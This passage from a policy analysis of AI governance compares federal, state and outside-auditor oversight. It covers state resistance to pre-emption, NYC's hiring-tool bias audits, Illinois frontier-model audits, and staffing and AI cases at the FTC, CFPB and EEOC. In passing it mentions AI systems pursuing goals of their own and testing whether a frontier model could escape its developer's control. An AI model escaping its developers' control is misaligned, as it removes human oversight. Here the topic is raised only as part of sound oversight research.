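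Attorneys general from both parties have repeatedly opposed federal pre-emption of state AI laws. In 2025, 40 of them wrote to Congress against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. The leading signatories were from Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed another letter against a moratorium. They warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated, according to Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI* (2025).

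More than 260 state legislators signed a letter against the ten-year ban in June 2025, and about 200 signed another in June 2026 against the three-year pre-emption clause in the draft Great American AI Act. Only 51 signed both, according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

The 2026 letter organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had a harder case to make, because the draft would have left state laws on deployment in place. The legislators argued that a ban on state laws about developing AI models would still block rules against building systems that discriminate against workers or homebuyers. They also expected technology companies to argue in court for a broad reading of the clause, to overturn laws that Congress had meant to spare.

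By September 2026, some attorneys general wanted much more from the federal government. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans with Comprehensive Framework* (2026) describes a letter in which 26 of them ask for federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to AI incidents and international cooperation to pace AI's progress. They also want a ban on pre-emption and full authority for state officials to enforce the federal rules. The attorneys general of Ohio, Tennessee and Utah signed the November letter but not this one. They may still oppose pre-emption, and may not have signed because doing so meant supporting much more regulation.

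The NCSL draft is more cautious. It proposes a voluntary database of AI incidents and "narrow baseline expectations" for high-risk uses. But it too proposes that Congress require tests of the most advanced generative systems before release, for dangers such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. Many defenders of state power thus accept the case for federal testing of frontier models but reject giving up state law in return.

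### Why states set up AI committees

*Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined what state policymakers say they are trying to achieve. It found that 31 states had set up a committee to study AI, and it analysed the reports that 18 of those states had published. It counted a motive only if a report explicitly gave it as the committee's mission or goal, and one report could have several. Responsible governance appeared in 15 reports, economic growth in 11 and better government operations in 10, but the study could not determine which motive mattered most.

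Supporters of state oversight often say that states acted because Washington had not. Migineishvili and colleagues describe the background the same way, and their coding scheme includes "lack of federal oversight" as a motive, but they do not report how many committees had that motive.

The reports discuss AI's benefits more fully than its risks. The researchers gave each report up to two points each for how fully it discussed the benefits and the risks of AI in a sector. For government services, the 18 reports together scored 30 of 36 points on benefits and 21 on risks.

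The risks that the committees discussed often fit the argument from local harm. Half the reports warned that AI may work less well for some groups of people, as did 17% of the research documents the study compared them with. None of the reports discussed the danger of an AI system pursuing goals of its own, which 48% of the research documents covered. State officials seem to be watching for discrimination, but these reports give little reason to rely on those officials to oversee the gravest risks of advanced AI.

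The study also weakens the claim that decentralisation protects against capture. Companies can lobby state governments as well as the federal government, and of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from industry and only three from civic groups.

These findings are based on documents, not interviews with officials, and cover only states that had already chosen to study AI. States less interested in AI may have even weaker motives.

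### When one state's rules reach the whole country

Critics object that a large state can in effect regulate for the whole country. An essay on the website of the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that the size of a state's economy should give it no authority over Americans elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let stand a California ban on selling pork from pigs raised in certain conditions, even if the pigs were raised in other states. The essay argues that some AI bills go further than that ban because they could force a developer to change the product itself or deny it to all Americans.

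A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, draws on *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona*, in which the Supreme Court held that Arizona could not set the length of trains. A developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state, just as a railway could not sensibly rebuild its trains at each border.

This objection is persuasive against rules about how developers build models, but much less so against rules for deployers. New Jersey can require an employer to justify a screening tool used for jobs there, and the employer can follow other rules elsewhere. States can also limit the burden on developers by copying one another's rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that states try out new policies while working to harmonise them.

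Past practice in Congress also gives some support to state oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that Congress does not usually pre-empt state law without replacing it with a federal rule, and that differences between state laws are not normally reason enough to pre-empt them. Defenders of state oversight cite nationwide settlements as a remedy for uneven enforcement, but those settlements are another way for a few states to set rules for the rest.

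### The argument in Canada and the European Union

Canadian provinces have a firmer claim than American states because Canada's constitution gives them authority over most contracts and employment. Quebec also acted on automated decisions before Ottawa did, which supports the argument that lower levels of government can move faster. But the argument that one level can catch what another misses is weaker in provinces whose own privacy acts replace the federal one. If Quebec's privacy regulator neglects a local employer's screening tool, the federal privacy commissioner usually cannot bring a parallel case.

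The EU's AI Act leaves most deployers under national authorities, and the best argument for this is local knowledge. An employer's use of a screening tool, for example, also raises questions of national employment law, which a member state's courts and equality body already handle.

The argument from speed is weaker for member states, because many were late in setting up their authorities. Member states also add little enforcement for the systems that the Act assigns exclusively to the AI Office, since a national authority can only ask the Office to act.

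### How to test the case for local oversight

New Jersey offers an unusually direct test of the argument from redundancy. The state's civil rights division has the legal authority to hear the kind of claims that the EEOC has dropped. The argument will have strong support if the division investigates many of these claims and gets employers to change faulty tools. If it takes up almost none, the state will have preserved a legal right but provided little oversight.

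The time from a first complaint to a corrected tool would measure speed better than the number of bills passed. It would also help to know whether offices outside the few most active states complete their own AI cases or only join other states' settlements.

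## The case for outside auditors, and New York City's test of it

Supporters of central oversight and supporters of local oversight both assume that some government can employ people able to test AI systems. Supporters of outside auditing doubt that any level of government will employ enough of them. They want private auditors to examine AI systems, much as accountants examine company books, while the government decides who may audit and checks the auditors' work.

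A scheme for outside audits has to specify who sets the standard, who approves the auditors, who pays them, what they may see and what follows a bad result. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a scheme for companies that develop frontier models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) will require yearly audits of the largest of these companies from 2028. New York City's Local Law 144 covers hiring tools and has been in force since July 2023, so it is the only one of the three with results.

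| | Ball's proposal | Illinois, from 2028 | New York City, since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Each licensed private body | The developer, on topics the statute lists | City rules, which fix the statistics but no pass mark |
| Who approves the auditor | A government commission | The developer picks one that meets the statute's tests | The employer picks an independent one |
| Who pays | Private funders | The developer | The employer |
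| What the auditor may see | Left to each private body | All materials "reasonably necessary" | No guaranteed access |
| What follows a bad result | Possible loss of protection from lawsuits | A published report; possible fines | Publication |

### Licensed private regulators

Under Ball's plan, a legislature sets up a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which certifies the company if it meets the standards and then audits it every year.

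Joining is voluntary. A developer that joins is protected from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) when its customers misuse a model and harm someone. It loses that protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body. To prevent this, the commission could revoke that body's licence, and every company it had certified would lose protection at once. Careful developers would then have a reason to avoid a body that tolerates careless ones. Ball admits that this penalty is crude. There are few frontier developers, so a single revocation could expose much of the industry to lawsuits, and a commission might therefore hesitate to use the power.

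Ball does not rely heavily on the shortage of experts. Fixed pay scales and slow hiring may make recruitment harder for governments, but Ball notes that the American and British AI safety institutes seem to have hired able staff. Ball worries more about funding. Export controls on AI chips have often had support from both parties in Congress, yet Ball says Congress has not properly funded the bureau that enforces them. Ball also expects companies to share commercial secrets more readily with a neutral private body than with a regulator that might use them in a legal case.

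Private bodies could pay specialists more than a government can, but they would hire from the same small pool. Ball expects some of their staff to come from AI companies and to have a financial stake in them. Possible safeguards in the plan include making staff sell such holdings and capping the share of staff with industry experience.

As it stands, this plan would not help the rejected job applicant, because Ball designed it to prevent physical injury and property loss. Legislators could extend it to algorithmic bias, but Ball says they would then have to protect participating companies from civil rights claims. The applicant could then lose her claim against the software's developer and would have to trust the auditor instead.

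### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois requires audits for frontier models, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state to do so. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. The Illinois law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

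Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and its own framework, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a step from disclosure to independent verification.

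The audit does not establish that a model is safe, and a developer that promises little in its framework may pass easily. The law firm Akerman compares the act to federal securities law, because both make companies disclose information and leave the public to judge it.

Illinois gives auditors much better access than New York City does. Auditors there may see unredacted documents, although the company can make them read the documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. But the company still chooses its auditor, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient.

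The state would struggle to check the auditors' work. The company must publish the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, but it may first remove trade secrets and security details. Another clause implies that officials will sometimes hold an unredacted copy but does not entitle them to one. Latham & Watkins reports that only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company the act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

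A federal law could eventually replace these audits without pre-empting them. If the federal government adopted equivalent or stricter rules on incident reports and independent audits, the Illinois General Assembly would let developers comply with those instead.

For now, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before those standards exist.

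### What New York City asks of employers

Local Law 144 requires an employer that uses an automated hiring tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one unless another law requires it.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group by dividing the group's pass rate by that of the group with the highest pass rate. For the tool that rejected the warehouse applicant, the women's ratio would be 0.67, below the federal four-fifths mark of 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

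Under this law, an employer may publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. The city's legislators set no pass mark and relied on publicity instead. They expected applicants to avoid biased tools and employers to look for fairer ones.

The city's rules define covered tools narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they apply only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule human judgment. Two employers can therefore use the same software on similar applicants while only one has to commission an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

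### Searching for the audits

In October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

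Readers cannot tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use such a tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding a bad result. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether the missing audit breaks the law. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is a poor guide to warehouse or restaurant jobs.

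Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish only good results. A low ratio could help an applicant or a federal agency sue, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the city's maximum fine of $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Several auditors interviewed for a companion study said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

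Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024 for *Auditing the Audits*, a study presented at the FAccT conference in 2025. They searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports, from 31 employers and software vendors. They found audits for only about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit usually contains many ratios, and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%, so this figure conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to.

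Missing data made even the good ratios doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 40 of 100 women pass and half of the men do, so the women's ratio is 0.8. Another 50 applicants have not stated their sex. If all 50 were women, the ratio would fall to 0.53 if none of them passed, because the women's pass rate would be 40 out of 150, and rise to 1.2 if they all passed.

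Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to belong to a single group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some auditors also used data that had little to do with the employer. The law lets them pool results from several companies that use the same software, even though each company may set its own pass mark. About 16% of the reports relied on test data, and at least one auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, which provides no evidence of how the tool treats real applicants.

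### The state checks the city

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

The department relied on complaints and received very few. To find out why, the comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with questions about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of these test calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

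The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, their data and methods, and the way employers had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, but the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain.

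The choice of companies limited what either review could find. The department took the 32 names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. The sample therefore excluded employers that had published nothing, the ones most likely to have ignored the law.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complainants, better tracking of complaints, staff training and help from the city's technology office. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Repeating the test calls would be a cheap way to check whether the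 promised changes have worked.

### Definitions, staffing or the audits themselves?

The law's definition is probably the main reason so few audits appeared. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt as long as human managers play the main part in decisions. More inspectors would therefore help only against employers that wrongly claim the exemption, and only if the inspectors could see how managers use the tool. The state bills that Fisher Phillips describes would close this gap in the definition and let applicants sue employers, vendors and developers.

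Sources differ on whether the department had the power to look for violations. *Null Compliance* concludes that the law gives it no proactive power to investigate or demand records, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement. Both may be right, since officials can search company websites without any special power but need one to obtain internal documents.

Staffing explains less of the city's failure than the department suggested. Its officials judged potential violations without using their workbook for such investigations or consulting the city's technology office, though both were available. The comptroller's staff, who normally audit public bodies, found 17 times as many problems in the same documents. This is awkward for supporters of outside auditing, because the failure did not come from a lack of rare specialists. The department would have caught many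 of the faults with better procedures and more determination.

The audits were also poorly designed. An auditor could follow the rules and still produce a report, based on data pooled from several employers, that revealed almost nothing about the employer that posted it. Auditors often could not get the data they needed, because the software vendor held it and the city's law places duties only on employers. A larger department could have enforced the rules more strictly, but applicants would still have learned little from the audits.

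The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. *Null Compliance* reports that one company said it uses automated tools elsewhere but has stopped using them for jobs in New York City. That removes the risk of a biased tool, but nobody knows whether the company's human recruiters treat applicants more fairly.

### Would licensed auditors do better?

Defenders of outside auditing can reply that New York City never tried the full model. Its auditors needed no licence and had no right to see the software, and a bad result had no legal consequences. Gerchick and colleagues recommend giving auditors enough access to run their own tests without handing over the vendor's code. They also recommend that employers register an audit with the regulator before using a tool. Registration would help with null compliance by making missing audits visible, but only if the law also stopped employers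 from deciding for themselves whether they are covered.

If auditors needed a licence, they would risk losing it for bad work. Licensing would also let a small public office concentrate on a few firms, since only 11 auditors produced the reports in the 2025 study. If an auditor signs ten bad reports and the government thoroughly rechecks one report in ten, chosen at random, the chance of catching at least one bad report is about 65%. That may be enough to deter an auditor whose whole business depends on its licence.

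That figure assumes that the government's checkers recognise every bad report they see. If they noticed only one fault in 17, as the city's department did by the comptroller's count, the chance would fall to about 6%. Private auditors can reduce the number of specialists a government needs, but the government still needs some of its own.

Licensing would not remove the auditor's dependence on its client either, because in Ball's plan, in Illinois and under the White House accord, the company being audited still chooses its auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one New York auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on most applicants. They found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. Employers may have withheld failing reports, so this does not prove that the auditor was lenient, but it shows how little the public can learn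 when clients choose the auditor and control the release of its report.

Mandatory access would probably improve the audits more than licences alone, because even a licensed auditor without the vendor's data has to work with whatever the employer supplies. Illinois will test part of this idea from 2028, although its auditors will examine companies' safety procedures, which are harder to measure than pass rates.

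### The questions that divide the three views

Much of the disagreement between supporters of central oversight, local oversight and outside auditing concerns facts that evidence could settle:

- **Who has expertise they can use?** Supporters of central oversight count on a national laboratory, supporters of local oversight on officials who know the sector, and supporters of auditing on private firms. New York City's department had access to technical advice that it did not use, so staff numbers alone will not settle this. It matters more how many systems each office has actually tested.
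- **Who acts?** A federal agency may decline a whole class of cases, a state may pass a law and neglect it, and an auditor may go easy on a client. The best evidence is a record of completed investigations that led a company to change its system.
- **Does divided capacity add up?** Several small offices may catch one another's mistakes or all miss the same tools. In New York, a state office found faults that a city office had overlooked, but it could not make the city pursue them.
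- **Can any level examine a frontier model?** A bias audit needs a statistician and the right data. Testing whether a model could help to build a weapon or escape its developer's control takes much rarer skills and far deeper access. If neither governments nor private auditors have these, moving the legal power from one level to another will not provide them.

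## US federal agencies: staff, expertise and cases

Three federal agencies do much of the policing of AI that companies use on American consumers and workers. The FTC covers most businesses, the EEOC covers employers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) covers lenders and payment companies. Bullock's claim that the federal government has far more regulatory capacity than the states depends partly on agencies like these. Each still has more than a thousand staff, but all three have shrunk since 2024, and even before the cuts they had few people who could examine an algorithm.

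### Staff and budgets since 2024

The FTC figures come from the agency's published staffing history. The CFPB's 2024 figure comes from ABA Banking Journal (2026), and its latest figure comes from Gradler's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026), a memo from the bureau's deputy director to its acting director. The EEOC's 2024 figure comes from its staff union, AFGE, and its later figures come from the agency's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). Federal fiscal years run from October to September.

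| Agency | Staff in 2024 | Latest figure | Change | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 1,292 FTE | 1,225 FTE (fiscal 2025) | −5% | $425.7 million in 2024; $383.6 million in 2026 |
| CFPB | 1,758 employees | 1,174 employees (March 2026) | −33% | $755.1 million in 2024; about $568.6 million in 2026 |
| EEOC | 2,246 FTE | 1,803 FTE (budgeted for fiscal 2026) | −20% | $455 million in 2025; $435.4 million in 2026 |

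The FTC has lost more people than its 5% staffing decline suggests, because an employee who left in June 2025 still counts for most of fiscal 2025. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *FY 2025 Report on the FTC’s Top Management and Performance Challenges* (2026) lists about 250 departures that fiscal year, nearly double the usual number, after the agency offered staff incentives to leave. The FTC hired three lawyers between January and September 2025. But it had between 1,100 and 1,160 FTEs throughout the 2010s, so the cuts have mostly reversed the growth of the early 2020s.

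The FTC's plans for 2027 depend on money it does not yet have. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $426.7 million and 1,183 full-time equivalent staff. The staffing figure for 2026 is also 1,183, but it is based on the 2025 budget, before Congress cut funding by a tenth. The EEOC may also shrink further. In April 2026, House Republicans proposed giving it $379.5 million for 2027, about $76 million less than the White House wanted, according to Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026).

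### How many technologists?

The FTC started with few technologists. Digiday's *As the FTC takes aim at tech giants* counted nine in the whole agency and reported that the most senior, Erie Meyer, had just left. In February 2023 the agency announced an Office of Technology to support its investigations and lawsuits. The agency's chief technology officer, Stephanie Nguyen, said the work could include examining companies' claims about their AI products (Washington Times, 2023).

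Two years later the FTC replaced Nguyen with Jake Denton, a former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief* (2025). The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025) still listed the office that December, under an acting head. The agency's budget request does not give the size of the office's staff. It assigns 71 FTEs to privacy and identity protection and 38 to litigation technology and analysis, but neither figure shows how many people can test a model.

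The Trump administration dismissed up to 20 technologists from the CFPB on 13 February 2025, according to the news outlet Context. They had investigated AI, algorithms and confusing app designs, and were looking into whether lenders clearly explained how AI tools made mortgage decisions. Meyer, who had moved to the CFPB as chief technologist and resigned days before the dismissals, said the bureau had lost all or nearly all of its technologists.

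Federal courts made the CFPB reinstate its dismissed fixed-term employees by the end of March 2025, and American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* reports that the technologists were among them. Their contracts run for less than four years, however, and the bureau began hiring technologists in 2022. By January 2026, 575 employees had resigned or reached the end of their terms, and the CFPB has not published how many were technologists. Gradler's memo lists 127 people in an Office of Technology and Innovation, but they run the bureau's computers, databases and cyber security, so they are no substitute for investigators who understand lending algorithms.

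The EEOC relied more on statisticians and labour economists, and Seyfarth Shaw reports that the agency has eliminated many of those roles. Bullock may therefore be right about the number of federal lawyers and investigators, but there is little evidence from these agencies to support a claim about AI specialists.

### The FTC's AI cases

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026) describes Section 5 as the agency's main tool against misleading claims about AI, undisclosed AI use and improper data practices in automated decisions. The section applies to deployers as well as developers.

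The FTC's December 2023 case against Rite Aid shows the extent of this power. The pharmacy chain had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to look for suspected shoplifters. The complaint alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches and that employees followed customers, searched them or called the police as a result. False matches were more likely in areas where Black or Asian residents were the largest group. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance and agreed to delete the photographs and any algorithms it had built from them.

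Investigators could prove much of the Rite Aid case without examining the software. Over five days, the system matched one photograph more than 900 times in over 130 shops from New York to Seattle, too many for one person to have visited. The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The case required access to company records and someone able to analyse them, but not specialist knowledge of AI models. A biased hiring tool would be harder to expose, because wrongly rejecting an applicant does not produce such an obviously impossible result.

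Most of the FTC's other AI cases are about what companies told their customers. In September 2024 it announced five of them as Operation AI Comply. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", paid $193,000 after the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its work matched a human lawyer's. Ascend Ecom had promised that its AI tools would help customers earn thousands of dollars a month from online shops. It later accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and a $25 million judgment, part of which the FTC suspended because the defendants could not pay. Cases like this require staff who can trace money, but little expertise in AI.

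The FTC continued to bring such cases under President Trump. Workado advertised that its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy, but independent testing found 53%. Guessing would score 50% on an even mix of the two. The FTC's order forbids misleading claims about the product and requires the company to notify customers. To build this case, someone had to run the detector on texts of known origin and count the errors, which is a modest technical task.

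The Rytr case shows a change of policy more clearly. Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little information. In one of the five cases of September 2024, the FTC argued that the company was giving its users the means to deceive people. Ferguson, then a commissioner in the minority, dissented. In December 2025 the FTC, with Ferguson as chairman, set aside its order against Rytr, saying that the original complaint had failed to show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. One reasonable argument for this decision is that a tool that can write false reviews can also write honest ones. The FTC had already finished the case, so a shortage of staff cannot explain why it gave up the order.

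The agency currently has other priorities. Its budget request highlights children's safety online, alleged censorship by technology companies and health claims about treating gender dysphoria in children. As part of its work on children's safety, the FTC ordered seven companies in September 2025, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. But the two cases that the FTC presents as AI enforcement in its request, Workado and Ascend, concern false advertising, not a system that judged people, as Rite Aid's did. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the extra money he wants for 2027 would pay for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals. The FTC has also been recruiting seven statisticians, who could help with an AI case if its leaders chose to bring one.

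Even a willing FTC would struggle to win compensation for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the power the agency had long used to recover money for them in federal court. If a company has broken a specific consumer protection rule, the FTC can still sue for refunds directly. Otherwise it must win before its own administrative tribunal and then go to court, where it has to put a dollar figure on consumers' losses. The loss to a shopper whom a camera wrongly identified as a thief would be hard to value. The inspector general reports that in some of these cases the FTC now works with state enforcers, who can obtain money when it cannot.

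### The CFPB stopped before its budget fell

The CFPB can send examiners into banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and into some other lenders, without waiting for a complaint, which would be especially useful against faulty AI. It can also sue over unfair, deceptive or abusive practices. In 2022 it fined Hello Digit, a savings app, $2.7 million because the app's algorithm had caused overdrafts by moving money out of customers' accounts. The same year it told lenders that they must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when an algorithm makes the decision.

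In February 2025 the new leaders of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) ordered employees to stop work. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026) found that the orders paused 80 investigations and 274 examinations. By January 2026 the bureau had dismissed 18 of its lawsuits, withdrawn as plaintiff from another and opened only two new investigations. Neither a staff shortage nor a funding cut explains the initial stoppage, because the enforcement division still had 243 employees in April 2025 and Congress did not cut the bureau's funding cap until July.

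The bureau's leaders give several reasons for enforcing less. Gradler says they want to concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses, avoid novel legal theories and stop duplicating the work of other regulators. They accuse the previous director, Rohit Chopra, of overreach and of enlarging the enforcement division by about 100 people. They also prefer to resolve problems with companies cooperatively, and examiners must now read a "humility pledge" to each company before examining it.

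In some of the cases that the CFPB abandoned, state attorneys general were already joint plaintiffs, and they carried on and won good results for consumers. Gradler takes this as proof that the bureau was not needed. These results are good evidence that states can finish a case, but weaker evidence that they could have built it alone, because the CFPB had been involved from the start. State officials also cannot fully replace the bureau's examiners, because federal law generally keeps them from inspecting national banks.

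The bureau is now also short of money. The new law limits what it can draw from the Federal Reserve in 2026 to $466.8 million, less than the $526.4 million its approved 2025 budget included for pay. Gradler proposed cutting the staff to 556, with 50 people in enforcement instead of 137 and 77 in supervision instead of 350. A court order was still blocking layoffs in July 2026. The court has paused the dispute until shortly after the bureau has a confirmed director or, failing that, until 4 January 2027.

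The bureau's supervision has already shrunk, with 64 examinations scheduled for 2026. That is 40% fewer than the 107 Gradler gives for 2024, and 68% fewer than the 200 the inspector general counted for that year. Monthly complaints rose from about 534,700 in January 2025 to 897,000 in June 2026. Gradler attributes part of a longer surge to fraudulent and duplicate complaints. Software forwards most complaints to the companies concerned, so a lender may well answer a customer without anyone at the bureau looking at the lender's algorithm.

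Critics of the cuts expect them to encourage misconduct. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Context that wrongdoers "will only be emboldened". A dismissed employee said that, without people who understand the technology, harm may not become noticeable until it is too late. These are predictions, and they will be hard to check with so few examinations under way.

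### The EEOC and unequal outcomes

The EEOC's first lawsuit over hiring software needed almost no technical skill. The agency accused iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, of programming its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A rejected applicant exposed the rule by reapplying with a more recent date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled in August 2023 for $365,000.

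The EEOC could still bring the same case today because someone had deliberately written that age limit into the software. It would be much less likely to act against a tool that had learned from past hiring decisions to prefer men without anyone intending it, because the agency now closes charges based on disparate impact alone.

Other federal bodies have also moved away from disparate impact. Gradler's memo commits the CFPB to pursuing "actual intentional discrimination" with identified victims and rules out enforcement "based solely on statistical evidence". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money. But agencies cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991.

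President Trump argued in an April 2025 order that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, similarly argues in the agency's budget request that civil rights law should protect workers as individuals and guarantee equal opportunity, not equal results for groups. But if investigators must show that someone meant to discriminate, they will be unable to act against many faulty AI tools.

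Loss of staff does not explain this change. The EEOC resolved 90,743 charges in fiscal 2025, 4% more than the year before, although some were probably the disparate-impact charges that it closed without finishing the investigation. The agency can still force employers to hand over hiring records. In December 2025 a court ordered Vallarta, a California supermarket chain, to produce data for an investigation into whether it was excluding non-Hispanic applicants. An investigator would need similar records to test a screening tool for sex bias.

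The EEOC expects to need more data analysis because it plans to challenge diversity programmes that it considers discriminatory. According to its budget request, these cases will often require expert witnesses and large sets of hiring data. If the EEOC rebuilds its statistical staff for this purpose, a later administration could assign the same people to examine AI tools.

The EEOC filed 94 discrimination lawsuits in fiscal 2025, which SGR Law (2026) describes as one of the lowest totals in a decade. One reason is that the commission lacked a quorum from January 2025, when President Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, until that November. Without a quorum, it had no legal authority to start its larger and more complex cases, regardless of its staff's capacity. A case about a widely used hiring tool would probably be one of these.

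The EEOC also relies on state and local agencies, which it pays to investigate job discrimination charges under agreements that divide the work. In fiscal 2025, those agencies resolved 40,923 charges.

### Approval before sale at the FDA

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and the developer of an AI system that helps to diagnose disease must usually obtain its permission before selling the system. The agency can therefore review a system before any patient suspects a problem with it. By January 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices. Developers must supply the evidence for the review, which solves much of the access problem that investigators face at the other three agencies. Manufacturers also pay fees that help to fund the reviews, which solves some of the funding problem.

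In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said it would spare device reviewers and inspectors. The FDA also has power mainly over developers, and its review before sale may not reveal that a hospital will use an authorised device badly, or on patients unlike those in the developer's tests.

### Lost ability and changed policy

An agency can recover much faster from its leaders' unwillingness to act than from a lack of experts. The clearest retreats at the CFPB, the EEOC and the FTC came from decisions by their leaders. New leaders could use a memo to restart the CFPB's investigations and reopen the EEOC to disparate-impact charges, though they could not easily revive lawsuits the CFPB has dismissed.

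Lost expertise will take longer to rebuild. The law firm Steptoe reports that about one in five lawyers who worked for the federal government at the end of 2024 had left by March 2026. Technical staff have left in larger numbers. *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year*, an item from the news aggregator Briefly, puts departures from federal technology and data jobs in 2025 at 19,519 and the net loss at 17,228, which implies only about 2,300 new arrivals. Most of these people probably ran government computer systems and never investigated a company, but agencies that want to hire AI investigators will have to compete with departments that need to replace their own engineers.

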